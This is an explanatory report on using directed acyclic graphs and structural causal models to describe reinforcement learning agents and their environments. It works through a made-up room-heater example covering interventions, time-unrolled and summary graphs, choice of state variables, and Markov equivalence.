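# Directed acyclic graphs of agents and their environments: what arrows and missing arrows mean

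## Agents, environments and causal graphs: the basic ideas

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use DAGs to show which variables they think cause which others. DAGs also suit reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The program's actions change its surroundings, and those changes affect what it does next. Researchers can draw each of these dependencies in a DAG and ask what would happen if someone altered one.

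### The loop between agent and environment

The usual account of reinforcement learning is in "Finite Markov Decision Processes", a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. They call the learner and decision maker the *agent*, and everything outside it the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a *reward*, a single number, and a new situation. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the long run, which may mean passing up a large reward now.

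Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's own motors and sensors, which most people would consider part of the agent. The calculation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even if the agent knows the formula, because the reward defines the task.

The *state* is the description of the environment that the agent uses to choose its action, and each measurable part of it is a *state variable*. In one of the textbook's examples, the environment is a bioreactor, a large vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The state is a list of temperature and other sensor readings, plus the ingredients in the vat and the target chemical. An action is a pair of numbers, a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces the chemical. A *policy* is the rule an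 agent uses to pick its action from what it observes. One recorded step (state, action, reward, next state) is a *transition*, and the log of an agent's behaviour is a list of transitions.

The standard model of all this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In an MDP a single function describes how the environment behaves:

p(s′, r | s, a)

The expression p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, when the current state is s and the agent takes action a. Nothing earlier than s and a appears in it. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A model of a car that records only its position doesn't meet this requirement, because the next position also depends on the speed. Adding speed to the state partly fixes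 the problem.

### A heater

From here on, this report uses a made-up example in which an agent controls the heater in one room. At each step, the agent reads the outdoor temperature O and the room temperature R, then sets the heater H to on (1) or off (0). The room temperature at the next step, R′, depends on O, R and H. The reward is highest when R′ equals the target of 20 degrees, and it falls as R′ moves away from the target in either direction.

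One step of this system has five variables and six arrows:

- from O to H and from R to H, because the agent reads both temperatures before it acts;
- from O, from R and from H to R′, because the weather, the warmth already in the room and the heater all affect how warm the room is next;
- from R′ to the reward.

The next state also includes the next outdoor temperature, which we can leave out of a drawing of a single step. Its only parent among these variables is O.

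Each variable in a DAG is a *node*. An arrow runs from a *parent* to a *child*, so O, R and H are the parents of R′, and the reward is its child. The *descendants* of a node are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forwards, so the descendants of H are R′ and the reward. (Some authors also count a node as its own descendant, which shortens certain theorems, but that convention is not used here.) A *path* is any chain of arrows that links two nodes without repeating a node, whichever way the arrows point. A *directed path* follows every arrow forwards. The route from H back to O and then forwards to R′ is a path but not a directed path, because it follows the arrow from O to H backwards.

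An acyclic graph has no loops, but it can still represent a thermostat, where the heater and the room affect each other, if the variables are dated. This is why R and R′ are separate nodes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes this standard solution for income and consumption, which also affect each other. Income in one period affects consumption in the next, which affects income after that.

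Reinforcement learning also uses *transition graphs*, which are easy to mistake for DAGs because they too have circles and arrows. Sutton and Barto draw one for a robot that collects empty cans. One circle stands for a high battery and another for a low battery, and the arrows show the possible transitions between them, with the probability of each. The graph has loops because the battery runs down and is recharged. Its circles are possible values of one variable, the battery level, which a DAG would show as a single node.

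### What the graph does to the probabilities

A DAG is also a compact way to write a probability distribution. For any variables at all, in any order, the chain rule of probability gives

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · … · P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

where each variable depends on everything before it in the list. If the list puts parents before their children, and the graph is right, then each factor needs only the parents:

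P(x1, …, xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of xi)

This is the *factorisation* of the distribution. For the heater it is

P(O, R, H, R′, Reward) = P(O) · P(R) · P(H | O, R) · P(R′ | O, R, H) · P(Reward | R′)

The third factor is the agent's policy, and the last two describe the environment. If every variable had two values, a full table of the joint distribution would need 31 separate numbers, while the factors need 16. The difference grows quickly with more variables.

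The factor P(R) is not conditioned on O. This is reasonable at the first time step if the room's starting temperature is unrelated to the weather. At later steps it is wrong, because past weather has already warmed or cooled the room, and a correct graph would have to include earlier times.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Arrows can connect three consecutive variables on a path in three ways, each with different consequences for which variables are associated in the data. To *condition* on a variable is to look only at cases where it has a particular value.

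In a *chain*, the arrows run one after another. *D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) gives an example in which childhood nutrition affects height, and height affects whether a person plays basketball. In this graph, nutrition is connected to playing basketball only through height, so the two are associated across the population but not among people of exactly the same height.

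In a *fork*, one variable has two children. To illustrate a mistaken causal story, Ambuehl and colleagues describe a firm that advertises heavily every December and sees its sales rise. The season drives both the advertising and much of the shopping, so advertising and sales would rise together even if the campaign had no effect. Comparing one December with another removes this source of association.

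A *collider* is a variable at which two arrows meet head to head. Sex and nutrition both affect height, so height is a collider on the path between them. Sex and nutrition can be independent in the population, since sharing an effect does not make two causes related, but conditioning on height creates an association between them. Hartwig and colleagues point out that among tall people, a woman is more likely than a man to have had good nutrition, because undernourished women are less likely than undernourished men to grow tall.

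Two fair coin tosses are independent. But if we keep only the pairs with exactly one head, either coin completely determines what the other must be, because if one shows heads, the other must show tails. The selection creates this dependence, since neither coin affects the other. The same thing happens in hospitals, where statisticians call it Berkson's paradox. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that if either of two unrelated diseases is enough to get a person admitted, then among patients the presence of one makes the other less likely.

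The heater example also has colliders, such as R′, whose parents include O and H. An analyst who studies only the steps at which the room ended up at 20 degrees has conditioned on this collider, and may find links among the weather, the starting temperature and the heater that differ from those across all steps. These three patterns are the basis of *d-separation*, the general rule for reading independences off a graph of any size.

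### The equations behind the arrows

So far the arrows could be mere bookkeeping for probabilities. What makes them causal is a set of equations underneath. A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable:

Xi = fi(parents of Xi, Ui)

For each variable, a function fi computes its value from its direct causes and from Ui, a random outside influence that stands for every cause the model leaves out. A probability distribution over the U's completes the model. The model's *causal diagram* has an arrow into each variable from every other variable that may appear in its equation.

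The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates such equations with a gas grill, leaving chance aside:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level, the flame and the meat take values from 0 to 3, and the other variables are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. In each equation, the variables on the right-hand side cause the one on the left, so cooking the meat some other way would not raise the gas level.

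An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. Under do(Flame = 1), which the encyclopedia illustrates with kerosene and a match, the second line becomes Flame = 1. The meat is now rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change affects only Flame's descendants. On the graph, the intervention erases the arrows into Flame and keeps the arrow out of it.

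According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the factorisation also follows from the equations if the U's are independent of one another. This independence fails when there is a *hidden common cause*, an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones.

### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y in cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its distribution when someone sets X to x. Higher values of X can predict higher values of Y even when raising X would lower Y.

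Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example of this in a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Younger patients recover more easily. Under treatment 0 the youngest 40% of the population would recover, and under treatment 1 somewhat fewer, say the youngest 30%, so treatment 0 is better. But its recorded success rate is zero, because all the patients who received it were too old to recover on either treatment. Treatment 1 cured 30 of every 80 patients who received it, or 37.5%. A program that learned from these records, without the patients' ages, would choose the worse treatment. If it assigned treatments itself, regardless of age, it would find recovery rates of 40% for treatment 0 and 30% for treatment 1.

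The heater can produce the same reversal. Suppose the room drifts a fifth of the way towards the outdoor temperature at each step, and the heater adds two degrees:

R′ = R + 0.2 × (O − R) + 2H + U

where U is a random draught that averages zero. Suppose also that the agent's policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room would otherwise fall below 18 degrees. Let the room start at 20 degrees, and let half the days be freezing (O = 0) and half mild (O = 15).

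| Outdoor temperature | Average R′, heater off | Average R′, heater on | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 18 | switches it on |
| 15 | 19 | 21 | leaves it off |

An observer who only watches the agent sees the room at 18 degrees when the heater is on and 19 when it is off, so the heater appears to cool the room by one degree. But forcing the heater on every day, do(H = 1), gives an average of 19.5, and forcing it off gives 17.5, so the heater warms the room by two degrees. The observed comparison is misleading because the agent turns the heater on only when it is freezing outside. Under do(H = 1), the policy no longer sets the heater, so the arrows from O and R into H are removed and a running heater is no longer evidence about the weather.

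People can replace an equation in the real world as well as on paper. A randomised drug trial uses a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so education and insurance, which would normally play a part, no longer do. Ambuehl and colleagues give the military draft lottery as another example. It cut the usual link between a man's background and his service, which let economists estimate the effect of service itself. Such experiments are often easier with artificial agents. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) run trained agents in a simulator, where an analyst can pause the simulation, change one variable and let the agent continue.

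### Where the pictures come from

These graphs have two main sources. One is the *influence diagram* of decision analysis, which shows choices and uncertain events together. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates its first use to 1973, when analysts modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf had too many scenarios for an ordinary decision tree. The other is the causal graph, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1980s and which has roots in the biologist Sewall Wright's work of the 1920s. Pearl's *Influence Diagrams* argues that the early influence diagrams had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning because they lacked a formal basis for tasks such as encoding independence and computing probabilities efficiently. Causal influence diagrams, which mark an agent's decisions and rewards on a causal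 graph, draw on both sources.

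## Choosing the variables and drawing the loop over time

In the heater example, the five variables were already chosen. For a real system, a modeller starts with a program and a log and has to decide which of the quantities in them become nodes. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) argues that this choice is partly subjective, but that the world determines which equations among the chosen variables are right. If the variables are badly chosen, there may be no good equations relating them.

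### Three levels of detail

The coarsest drawing has one node each for the whole state, the action and the reward at each step. This is the usual picture of an MDP, and it is often detailed enough for general points about reinforcement learning. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare the MDP with the contextual bandit, a simpler problem in which each decision stands alone. They highlight a single arrow that only the MDP has, from the action to the next state.

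For the heater, this drawing merges the outdoor temperature O and the room temperature R into one node S, and the next state S′ has arrows from S and H. If we split the state into its variables, there are six possible arrows from O, R and H to the next temperatures O′ and R′. Four of them exist, one from O to O′ and one each from O, R and H to R′. The arrows from R and H to O′ are missing because neither the room nor the heater changes the weather. The single-node drawing can't show this, and it would look the same if the heater's exhaust blew onto the outdoor thermometer. It also doesn't show that the reward depends on R′ and not on O′.

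Missing arrows between state variables also matter to programs that learn to predict their environment. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. Many learned models predict each variable from all the others, so a prediction about door A can go wrong because the clock shows a time that wasn't in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model that has one node for each state variable and keeps only the dependencies it needs. In simulated tasks, it was about as accurate on unfamiliar states as on familiar ones, while the accuracy of models that used every variable fell by 60 to 90% in some of the complex environments.

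At the third level, an analyst invents the variables. Déletang and colleagues suggest features computed from a whole run, such as "agent takes left path", and variables that stand for a hypothesis, such as "the agent avoids lava tiles". For the heater, a feature might be "the heater ran for more than half the night". A single node like this can replace hundreds of readings, and it often matches the question people want to ask.

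A feature may be misleading if it combines things with different effects. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes how researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease. They put patients on diets that raised or lowered it and got contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects, and a diet could raise the total through either one.

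The heater's equation shows the same problem in numbers. Rearranged, it is

R′ = 0.8 × R + 0.2 × O + 2H + U

Suppose an analyst replaces R and O with their average. A one-degree rise in the average then has no single effect on R′, because the effect depends on which temperature changed. Warming the room by two degrees raises the average by one degree and R′ by 1.6 degrees. If the weather is two degrees warmer instead, the average also rises by one degree, but R′ rises by only 0.4 degrees.

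A variable's list of values can also be too coarse. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a stuck front door that opens only with a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or not, is enough to explain whether the door opens. But if any push sets off the burglar alarm, the variable must distinguish between no push, a normal push and a solid push. A reasonable rule is to use the coarsest variables for which every intervention of interest still has a definite effect.

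### A graph with the agent's memory in it

In an MDP, the agent sees the state. Many real agents see only part of it and remember some of what they saw earlier. Déletang and colleagues use a graph with four nodes at each time step: the world state W, the observation O, the agent's memory M and its action A. (In this graph O is the observation, not the outdoor temperature.) It has four conditional probabilities:

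- P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁): the world changes, depending on its last state and the last action;
- P(oₜ | wₜ): the agent receives an observation of the world;
- P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ): the agent updates its memory with the observation;
- P(aₜ | mₜ): the agent acts on its memory.

The first two describe a *partially observable* MDP, where the agent gets only incomplete or noisy evidence of the state. The last two describe the inside of the agent, which an MDP drawing omits. Suppose the heater's controller never switches twice within ten minutes, to reduce wear. Its setting then depends on when it last switched, which can't be inferred from either temperature. M holds this information in the four-node graph, but a graph with only O, R and H has no node for it.

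The arrows missing from this graph matter as much as those in it. There is no arrow directly from W to M or A, so the world can affect the agent only through what it observes. There is also no arrow from M to the next W, so the agent's memory can affect the world only through its actions. An observation affects the action only through memory, even when the agent reacts immediately. The graph has no reward node because the agents have already finished training.

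Déletang and colleagues then turn each probability into a function with a random seed ω as an extra input, such as wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω). This makes the graph a structural causal model. If an analyst reruns the system with the same seed and changes one value, any difference in the outcome comes from that change, which makes the group's experiments on trained agents possible.

### Why the loop is not a cycle

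The heater's graph has no cycle because each variable refers to a particular time. Without those times, the equations can contradict each other. Suppose a single R stands for the room temperature at all times. On a mild day (O = 15), ignoring the draught, the equation becomes R = 0.8 × R + 3 + 2H, so R is 15 with the heater off and 25 with it on. But the policy is to switch the heater on at 15 degrees and off at 25, so no values of R and H satisfy both the equation and the policy.

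If each variable has a separate copy for each time step, the same rules give an ordinary history. A room that starts at 20 degrees cools to 19 and then to 18.2. It would next cool to 17.6, so the agent switches the heater on and the room warms to 19.6 instead.

Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point with a careless camper, who will go camping in early June unless the forest burns in May. If he goes, his campfire will burn the forest down. With one variable for "there is a fire", he camps exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he camps, so the equations have no solution. They also try one variable with three values: no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June. These equations have a solution, but they imply that starting a fire in June would cause him to go camping at the beginning of the month. Using one variable for a fire in May and another for a fire in June avoids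 both problems.

An *unrolled graph* does this for every variable. The heater, unrolled for two steps, has these arrows:

- from O₀ and R₀ to H₀;
- from O₀, R₀ and H₀ to R₁;
- from O₀ to O₁;
- from R₁ to the first reward;
- from O₁ and R₁ to H₁;
- from O₁, R₁ and H₁ to R₂;
- from O₁ to O₂;
- from R₂ to the second reward.

Each of the 14 arrows points from an earlier variable to a later one, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. This is true even of the arrow from R₀ to H₀, whose subscripts are the same, because the agent reads the thermometer before it sets the heater. The unrolled graph also includes the link between weather and room that the one-step drawing had to leave out. O₀ is a parent of both O₁ and R₁, so the two temperatures are associated from the second step on.

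### Folding the graph up again

An unrolled graph gets longer with every step. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes two shorter forms. One is the *window graph*, which covers only as many time points as the longest delay requires, two for the heater. It can stand for the whole history if the mechanisms stay the same over time, a condition called *causal stationarity*, even if the temperatures themselves drift. A heater with a fixed policy meets this condition, but an agent that is still learning doesn't, because its policy is one of the mechanisms and keeps changing.

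The other short form is the *summary graph*, which has one node per variable for all time steps. *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory* (2023) defines it as having an arrow from one variable to another if the unrolled graph has such an arrow at any delay. This reduces the heater's 14 arrows to seven. Two of them, O to O and R to R, go from a variable to itself because each temperature depends on its own past. Some authors leave out such self-arrows. The other five run from O to H, R to H, O to R, H to R, and R to the reward.

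The graph now has a loop from R to H and back to R. The system is the same, but the graph no longer shows that the room affects the heater within a step, while the heater affects the room one step later. A published graph of an agent that contains a loop may be a summary graph, so it helps to check.

The missing dates also make interventions ambiguous. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) warns that predictions from a summary graph may disagree with those from the underlying time-indexed model. Suppose someone turns the heater on for one extra step and leaves its later settings unchanged. The room is 2 degrees warmer at the next step, then 1.6, then 1.28, and the effect fades. If they keep the heater on for good, the room ends up 10 degrees warmer than with the heater always off. In the summary graph, both are interventions on H, and the same arrow from H to R represents both effects.

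Summary graphs remain popular partly because they are easy to make. *Inferring extended summary causal graphs from observational time series* (2022) points out that experts find it easier to propose a summary graph than to specify every delay. A summary graph may be enough for a first conversation about what affects what.

### How long should a step be?

For an agent, the natural time step is one decision, but logs are often coarser. Suppose the heater's log keeps only every second step, so O₁, R₁ and H₁ are lost. O₂ and R₂ both depend on O₁, so they stay associated even among cases with the same O₀, R₀ and H₀. An analyst with this log would see that outdoor and room temperature are associated at the same moment, and might draw an arrow from O₂ to R₂. The full graph has no such arrow, because the weather takes a whole step to affect the room.

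Hourly averages are worse because they can create a cycle. The agent may switch the heater several times in an hour, so the average heater setting and the average room temperature in the same row of the log affect each other. A DAG can't include arrows in both directions between them.

Butler and colleagues say that apparent same-moment effects often mean the sampling rate is too low. If the time steps are much too long, an algorithm may also get the direction of an arrow wrong, or even the whole structure. Some thinning of the data can still be useful because it smooths out random fluctuations unrelated to the mechanism.

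Very short time steps also cause problems. If the heater is a radiator that takes ten minutes to warm up and the log has a row for every second, the main effect of H appears hundreds of rows later. A window graph that covers only a few rows will miss it, while one that covers hundreds will include many irrelevant past values that make real effects harder to detect. Another solution is to add the radiator's own temperature as a state variable, so that each step depends only on the one before. Adding speed to a model of a car that records only position helps in the same way.

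### Nodes that restate other nodes

Wang and colleagues assume that no state variable affects another at the same moment. They note that this rules out redundant descriptions, such as a state that lists both the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of its hand. The angles determine the hand's position, so nobody can move the hand without changing the angles.

Logically dependent variables are a problem for a causal diagram because its equations are supposed to be replaceable one at a time. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a model with one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly". Setting the first to false and the second to true is logically impossible. Déletang and colleagues cite this discussion when they advise making variables logically independent if an analyst wants to be free to make any intervention.

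Variables linked by a sum cause the same trouble. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers the hours in a day that a person spends on four activities, which must add up to 24. A DAG that explains the association between the four numbers by a common cause, the person's decisions, wrongly implies that we could set all four to seven hours. It is also unclear what an intervention on one activity would be, since any extra hours must come from the others. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) discusses the cholesterol example, where LDL and HDL add up to the total. A standard causal model can't hold all three variables, so the paper extends the theory with explicit constraints and a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its equation. Most people who draw graphs will find it simpler to leave one of the variables out.

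A useful test for whether two variables should be separate nodes is whether someone could, in principle, change one without changing the other. In the heater example, the room temperature in Fahrenheit fails this test, so it shouldn't be a separate node. The thermometer reading passes because someone can hold a match to the thermometer without warming the room. The reward also passes, even though a formula computes it from R′, because a programmer could change the formula or a bug could corrupt the number.

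Analysts' features need the same check. An agent at a fork can't take both paths, so "takes the left path" and "takes the right path" are better as two values of one variable, with a third value if the agent might stop. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a train can reach a station by either of two tracks. To model an obstruction, they recommend a separate variable for whether each track is blocked, since both can be blocked at once.

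### Using a graph to choose the state

So far the graph has described a system whose state was already chosen. Recent work also uses DAGs to decide what the agent's state should contain. Gazi and colleagues point out that making the entire history the state always satisfies the Markov requirement, but this state is usually far too large to learn from. A designer can use a DAG to find a smaller set of variables that keeps the necessary information.

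*From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) gives a procedure for this. It works backwards from the last time step, and at each step it keeps the parents of the reward and any earlier variables needed to predict the next state. For the heater, it would keep O and R and drop a humidity reading that affected neither temperature. If we also dropped O, the state would no longer be Markov, because past room temperatures would carry information about the weather that the current one doesn't.

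Xu and colleagues proved that their state is minimal, meaning that if any variable is removed, the state no longer works in some environment consistent with the graph. But a neural network given only this state did worse than one given a plain window of recent observations in three of four synthetic settings. They suggest that variables which are redundant in theory can still help a network estimate the value of its actions from limited data. The best results came from a method that always keeps the minimal state and learns which extra variables to add.

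The choice of variables also depends on the designer's purpose. Wang and colleagues keep everything the agent can affect, plus anything that influences those variables. In their example, they keep both doors but not the clock. A state chosen only for opening door A would omit door B, and the robot would have to start again if someone later asked it to open door B.

Health apps are a good place to try these methods because each user provides so little data. In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2024) worked on HeartSteps, an app that decides five times a day whether to suggest a short bout of activity. The reward, a measure of the user's commitment to being active, comes only once a day. From an expert's DAG, they chose a state that includes the previous day's outcomes, the current context and the user's responses to suggestions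 so far that day, such as step counts. It leaves out the earlier suggestions because, in the DAG, they affect the reward only through the responses. A state with the suggestions in place of the responses would also be Markov. But the researchers proved that no alternative state of this kind allows a better policy than theirs, so a Markov state is not necessarily the best choice.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for ADAPT, a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients planned for autumn 2026. The system makes 12 decisions a week, but the outcome, how a patient feels about being active, is measured only weekly. In the experts' DAG, earlier weeks affect later ones only through this feeling and through how useful the patient finds the app, so estimates of these two variables can replace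 all the earlier weeks in the state. The DAG also includes a slower, harmful route in which too many suggestions may make the app seem less useful the next week, which may worsen the patient's feelings about activity the week after.

Liu and colleagues tested several versions in a simulator built from data on 28 participants in an earlier trial. Only one did better than sending suggestions at random, and its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had large effects. That version divided each weekly reward among the decisions that led up to it. All the versions used the same state and differed in how they handled rewards and future weeks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the DAG-based state helped.

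Gazi and colleagues knew of no real-world deployment in which an online reinforcement learning algorithm had explicitly used a causal DAG to learn more efficiently. One risk is that the experts' graph is wrong. If an injury three weeks ago still affects how a patient responds through a path that bypasses both weekly variables, the ADAPT state may omit information the agent needs. In simulations based on HeartSteps data, Gao and colleagues found that their own algorithm was robust to some errors in its DAG.

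## What an arrow claims

In a causal diagram, an arrow from X to Y means that X is an input to the equation for Y. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as Y "listening to" X. They also use double-headed arrows to mark an unrecorded cause that two variables share.

An arrow means only that one variable may directly affect another. The heater's equation for R′ includes the term 2H, so the graph has an arrow from H to R′. If the heating element burns out, the 2 becomes a 0, but the same graph still fits. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out an input. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three approaches to the subject, also defines arrows as possible direct effects.

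An unnecessary arrow therefore makes a graph vaguer but not wrong. A graph of the heater with an arrow from every variable to every later one would fit almost any room, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from it. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which the relationship between X and Y must require a non-trivial function. A broken heater would fail that test.

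### What an arrow leaves open

An arrow is "direct" only relative to the variables in the drawing. Suppose the reward is minus the distance between R′ and 20 degrees. Its only parent is R′. If we leave R′ out of the graph and substitute its equation, we get

Reward = −|0.8 × R + 0.2 × O + 2H + U − 20|

and now R, O and H are all parents of the reward. The system hasn't changed. In the other direction, a node for the radiator's own temperature would replace the arrow from H to R′ with two arrows, one into the radiator and one out of it. So nobody can say whether the heater affects the room "directly" without first seeing the list of nodes.

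The arrows also give no size or sign. Start the room at 20 degrees, ignore the draught and ask what switching the heater on does to the reward:

| Outdoor temperature | R′, heater off | R′, heater on | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 18 | +2 |
| 15 | 19 | 21 | 0 |
| 25 | 21 | 23 | −2 |

The path from H through R′ to the reward is the same in every row. The graph doesn't show the form of the equations either. The inputs add in the heater's equation but multiply in the gas grill's equation for the flame, so the grill's igniter does nothing when the gas is off. Both equations would appear as arrows meeting at one node.

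This limits what a graph can do for a decision maker. In the clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, let U be a patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1. With the numbers used earlier, a patient on treatment X recovers if

U < 0.4 − 0.1 × X

so 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. If we change the minus to a plus, the figures become 40% and 50%, and treatment 1 is the better choice. Both equations have the same inputs, so both clinics have the same graph. A program that knew only the graph could not tell which treatment to give.

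### Environment arrows and policy arrows

The arrows in a drawing of an agent depend on different things, even though they all look alike. The arrows into R′ exist because the walls leak heat and the heater produces it. The arrow into the reward exists because a programmer wrote a formula. The arrows from O and R into H exist only because of the agent's current policy.

Retraining the agent changes only the policy. Bareinboim and colleagues write do(π) for an intervention that replaces the action's equation with a new policy π. The intervention do(H = 1) is the special case in which the policy always switches the heater on. If the retrained agent ignores the outdoor thermometer, the arrow from O to H disappears, but the arrow from O to R′ stays because the walls leak as much heat as before.

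A designer can also add arrows into an action, which sometimes helps a lot. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a patient who receives two treatments in turn. The outcome is good exactly when the second treatment, coded 0 or 1, differs from the patient's initial condition, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A policy that chooses the second treatment from the patient's current condition alone succeeds half the time, because in this example the current condition carries no information about the initial one. A policy that also uses the initial condition always succeeds. The patient's biology is the same in both cases, and the graphs differ only in the arrows into the second treatment.

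The environment's equations still hold when the policy changes, but probabilities estimated from an old log may not. Another of the group's examples is a store that is either full or empty. The numbers are artificial, and stocking errors occur 90% of the time. Once a program places the orders, an empty store that orders nothing has an 82% chance of being full the next day, whichever policy the program follows. The estimate from the previous manager's records is 10%. Stocking errors, which nobody recorded, affected both the manager's orders and the next day's stock, so the days when the manager ordered nothing were unusual.

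### Leaving out the action

Some drawings show only the environment's variables and leave out the agent's action. The arrows that remain then have the policy hidden inside them.

If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no direct effect on it, then R′ = R + 2H + U. The agent still reads the outdoor thermometer and switches the heater on below 10 degrees, so the graph now has a chain, O → H → R′. If we leave out H, the chain becomes a single arrow from O to R′. A room that starts at 20 degrees ends at 22 on a freezing day and stays at 20 on a mild one, so colder weather leads to a warmer room.

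This arrow is correct in a sense, because colder weather does lead to a warmer room while that policy is running. But if the designer retrains the agent to ignore the outdoor thermometer, the arrow disappears, even though nobody has changed the room.

In the original, leaky room, the arrow from O to R′ would remain after retraining, but its strength would change. Under the agent's usual policy, the room ends only one degree warmer on a mild day than on a freezing one. With the heater permanently off, the difference is three degrees, so an analyst who left H out of the graph would overestimate the insulation.

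The general formula is

P^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The first factor is the policy and the second is the environment, so the probability on the left depends on both. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses the difference between P(s′ | s, a) and P^π(s′ | s) to find actions that do nothing. It counts an action as a cause of the next state, in a given state s, if the two distributions differ. But this comparison needs an agent that varies its behaviour. The heater's agent always does the same thing in the same state, so for every action in its log the two distributions are identical, even though the heater works.

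### Arrows that record only independence

So far, every arrow has stood for an input to an equation, but in many DAGs the arrows don't mean this. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, points out that a graph is only a geometric object, and that someone has to specify how it relates to the world. A purely *probabilistic* DAG represents only conditional independences, which are statements that once some variables are known, others carry no further information about one another.

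Dawid illustrates the difference with three graphs:

1. A → B → C
2. A ← B ← C
3. A ← B → C

The factorisation for the first is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). Since P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) both equal P(A, B), we can replace one with the other and get

P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B)

which is the factorisation for the third graph. The same replacement for B and C gives P(C) × P(B | C) × P(A | B), the factorisation for the second. Any probabilities that fit one of these graphs therefore fit all three. Each graph implies the same single fact, that A and C are independent given B.

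Two DAGs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences. This happens when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same *immoralities*, which are colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are Markov equivalent. The graph A → B ← C joins the same pairs but has an immorality at B. Unlike the other three, it implies that A and C are independent when B is unknown, so data can distinguish it from them.

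Let A be the heater (H), B the next room temperature (R′) and C the reward. Suppose that in a test the agent sets the heater by tossing a coin, so its setting is unrelated to the weather, and that the room starts each trial at 20 degrees. On the freezing and mild days of the earlier example, and without draughts, an analyst can always work out the heater's setting from the final temperature, because 16 or 19 degrees means off and 18 or 21 means on. A graph with the arrow reversed, from R′ to H, would describe this log just as well as the correct graph.

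### A node for outside intervention

To give the arrows causal meaning, Dawid adds a node F_A that records how A got its value. F_A is either "idle", meaning that A arose in the usual way, or one of A's possible values, meaning that someone set A to that value. F_A has no probability distribution because it describes a choice about how to run the system. Dawid calls a graph with such nodes an *augmented DAG*.

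In this approach, A has no causal effect on B if the distribution of B is the same whichever value someone sets A to. Adding F_A → A to the three graphs separates the first from the other two. It doesn't separate the second from the third, so the direction of the arrow between B and C still means nothing. A similar node for B would separate all three:

| Graph | If someone sets A | If someone sets B |
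|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B and C may change | C may change, but not A |
| A ← B ← C | neither B nor C changes | A may change, but not C |
| A ← B → C | neither B nor C changes | A and C may both change |

In the coin-toss test, the room ends at 18.5 degrees on average. If someone forces the heater on every time, the average rises to 19.5, which rules out the second and third graphs. Someone could also bring the room to exactly 20 degrees with a portable heater. This would raise the reward to its maximum without changing the coin tosses, a result that only the first graph allows.

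The augmented graph F_A → A → B has no arrow from F_A to B, which adds the assumption that, given the value of A, B does not depend on how A got that value. Dawid calls this by its standard name, *ignorability*, and warns that it is rarely justifiable. Ignorability holds for the heater in the coin-toss test but fails under the agent's usual policy, where a running heater is also a sign of cold weather.

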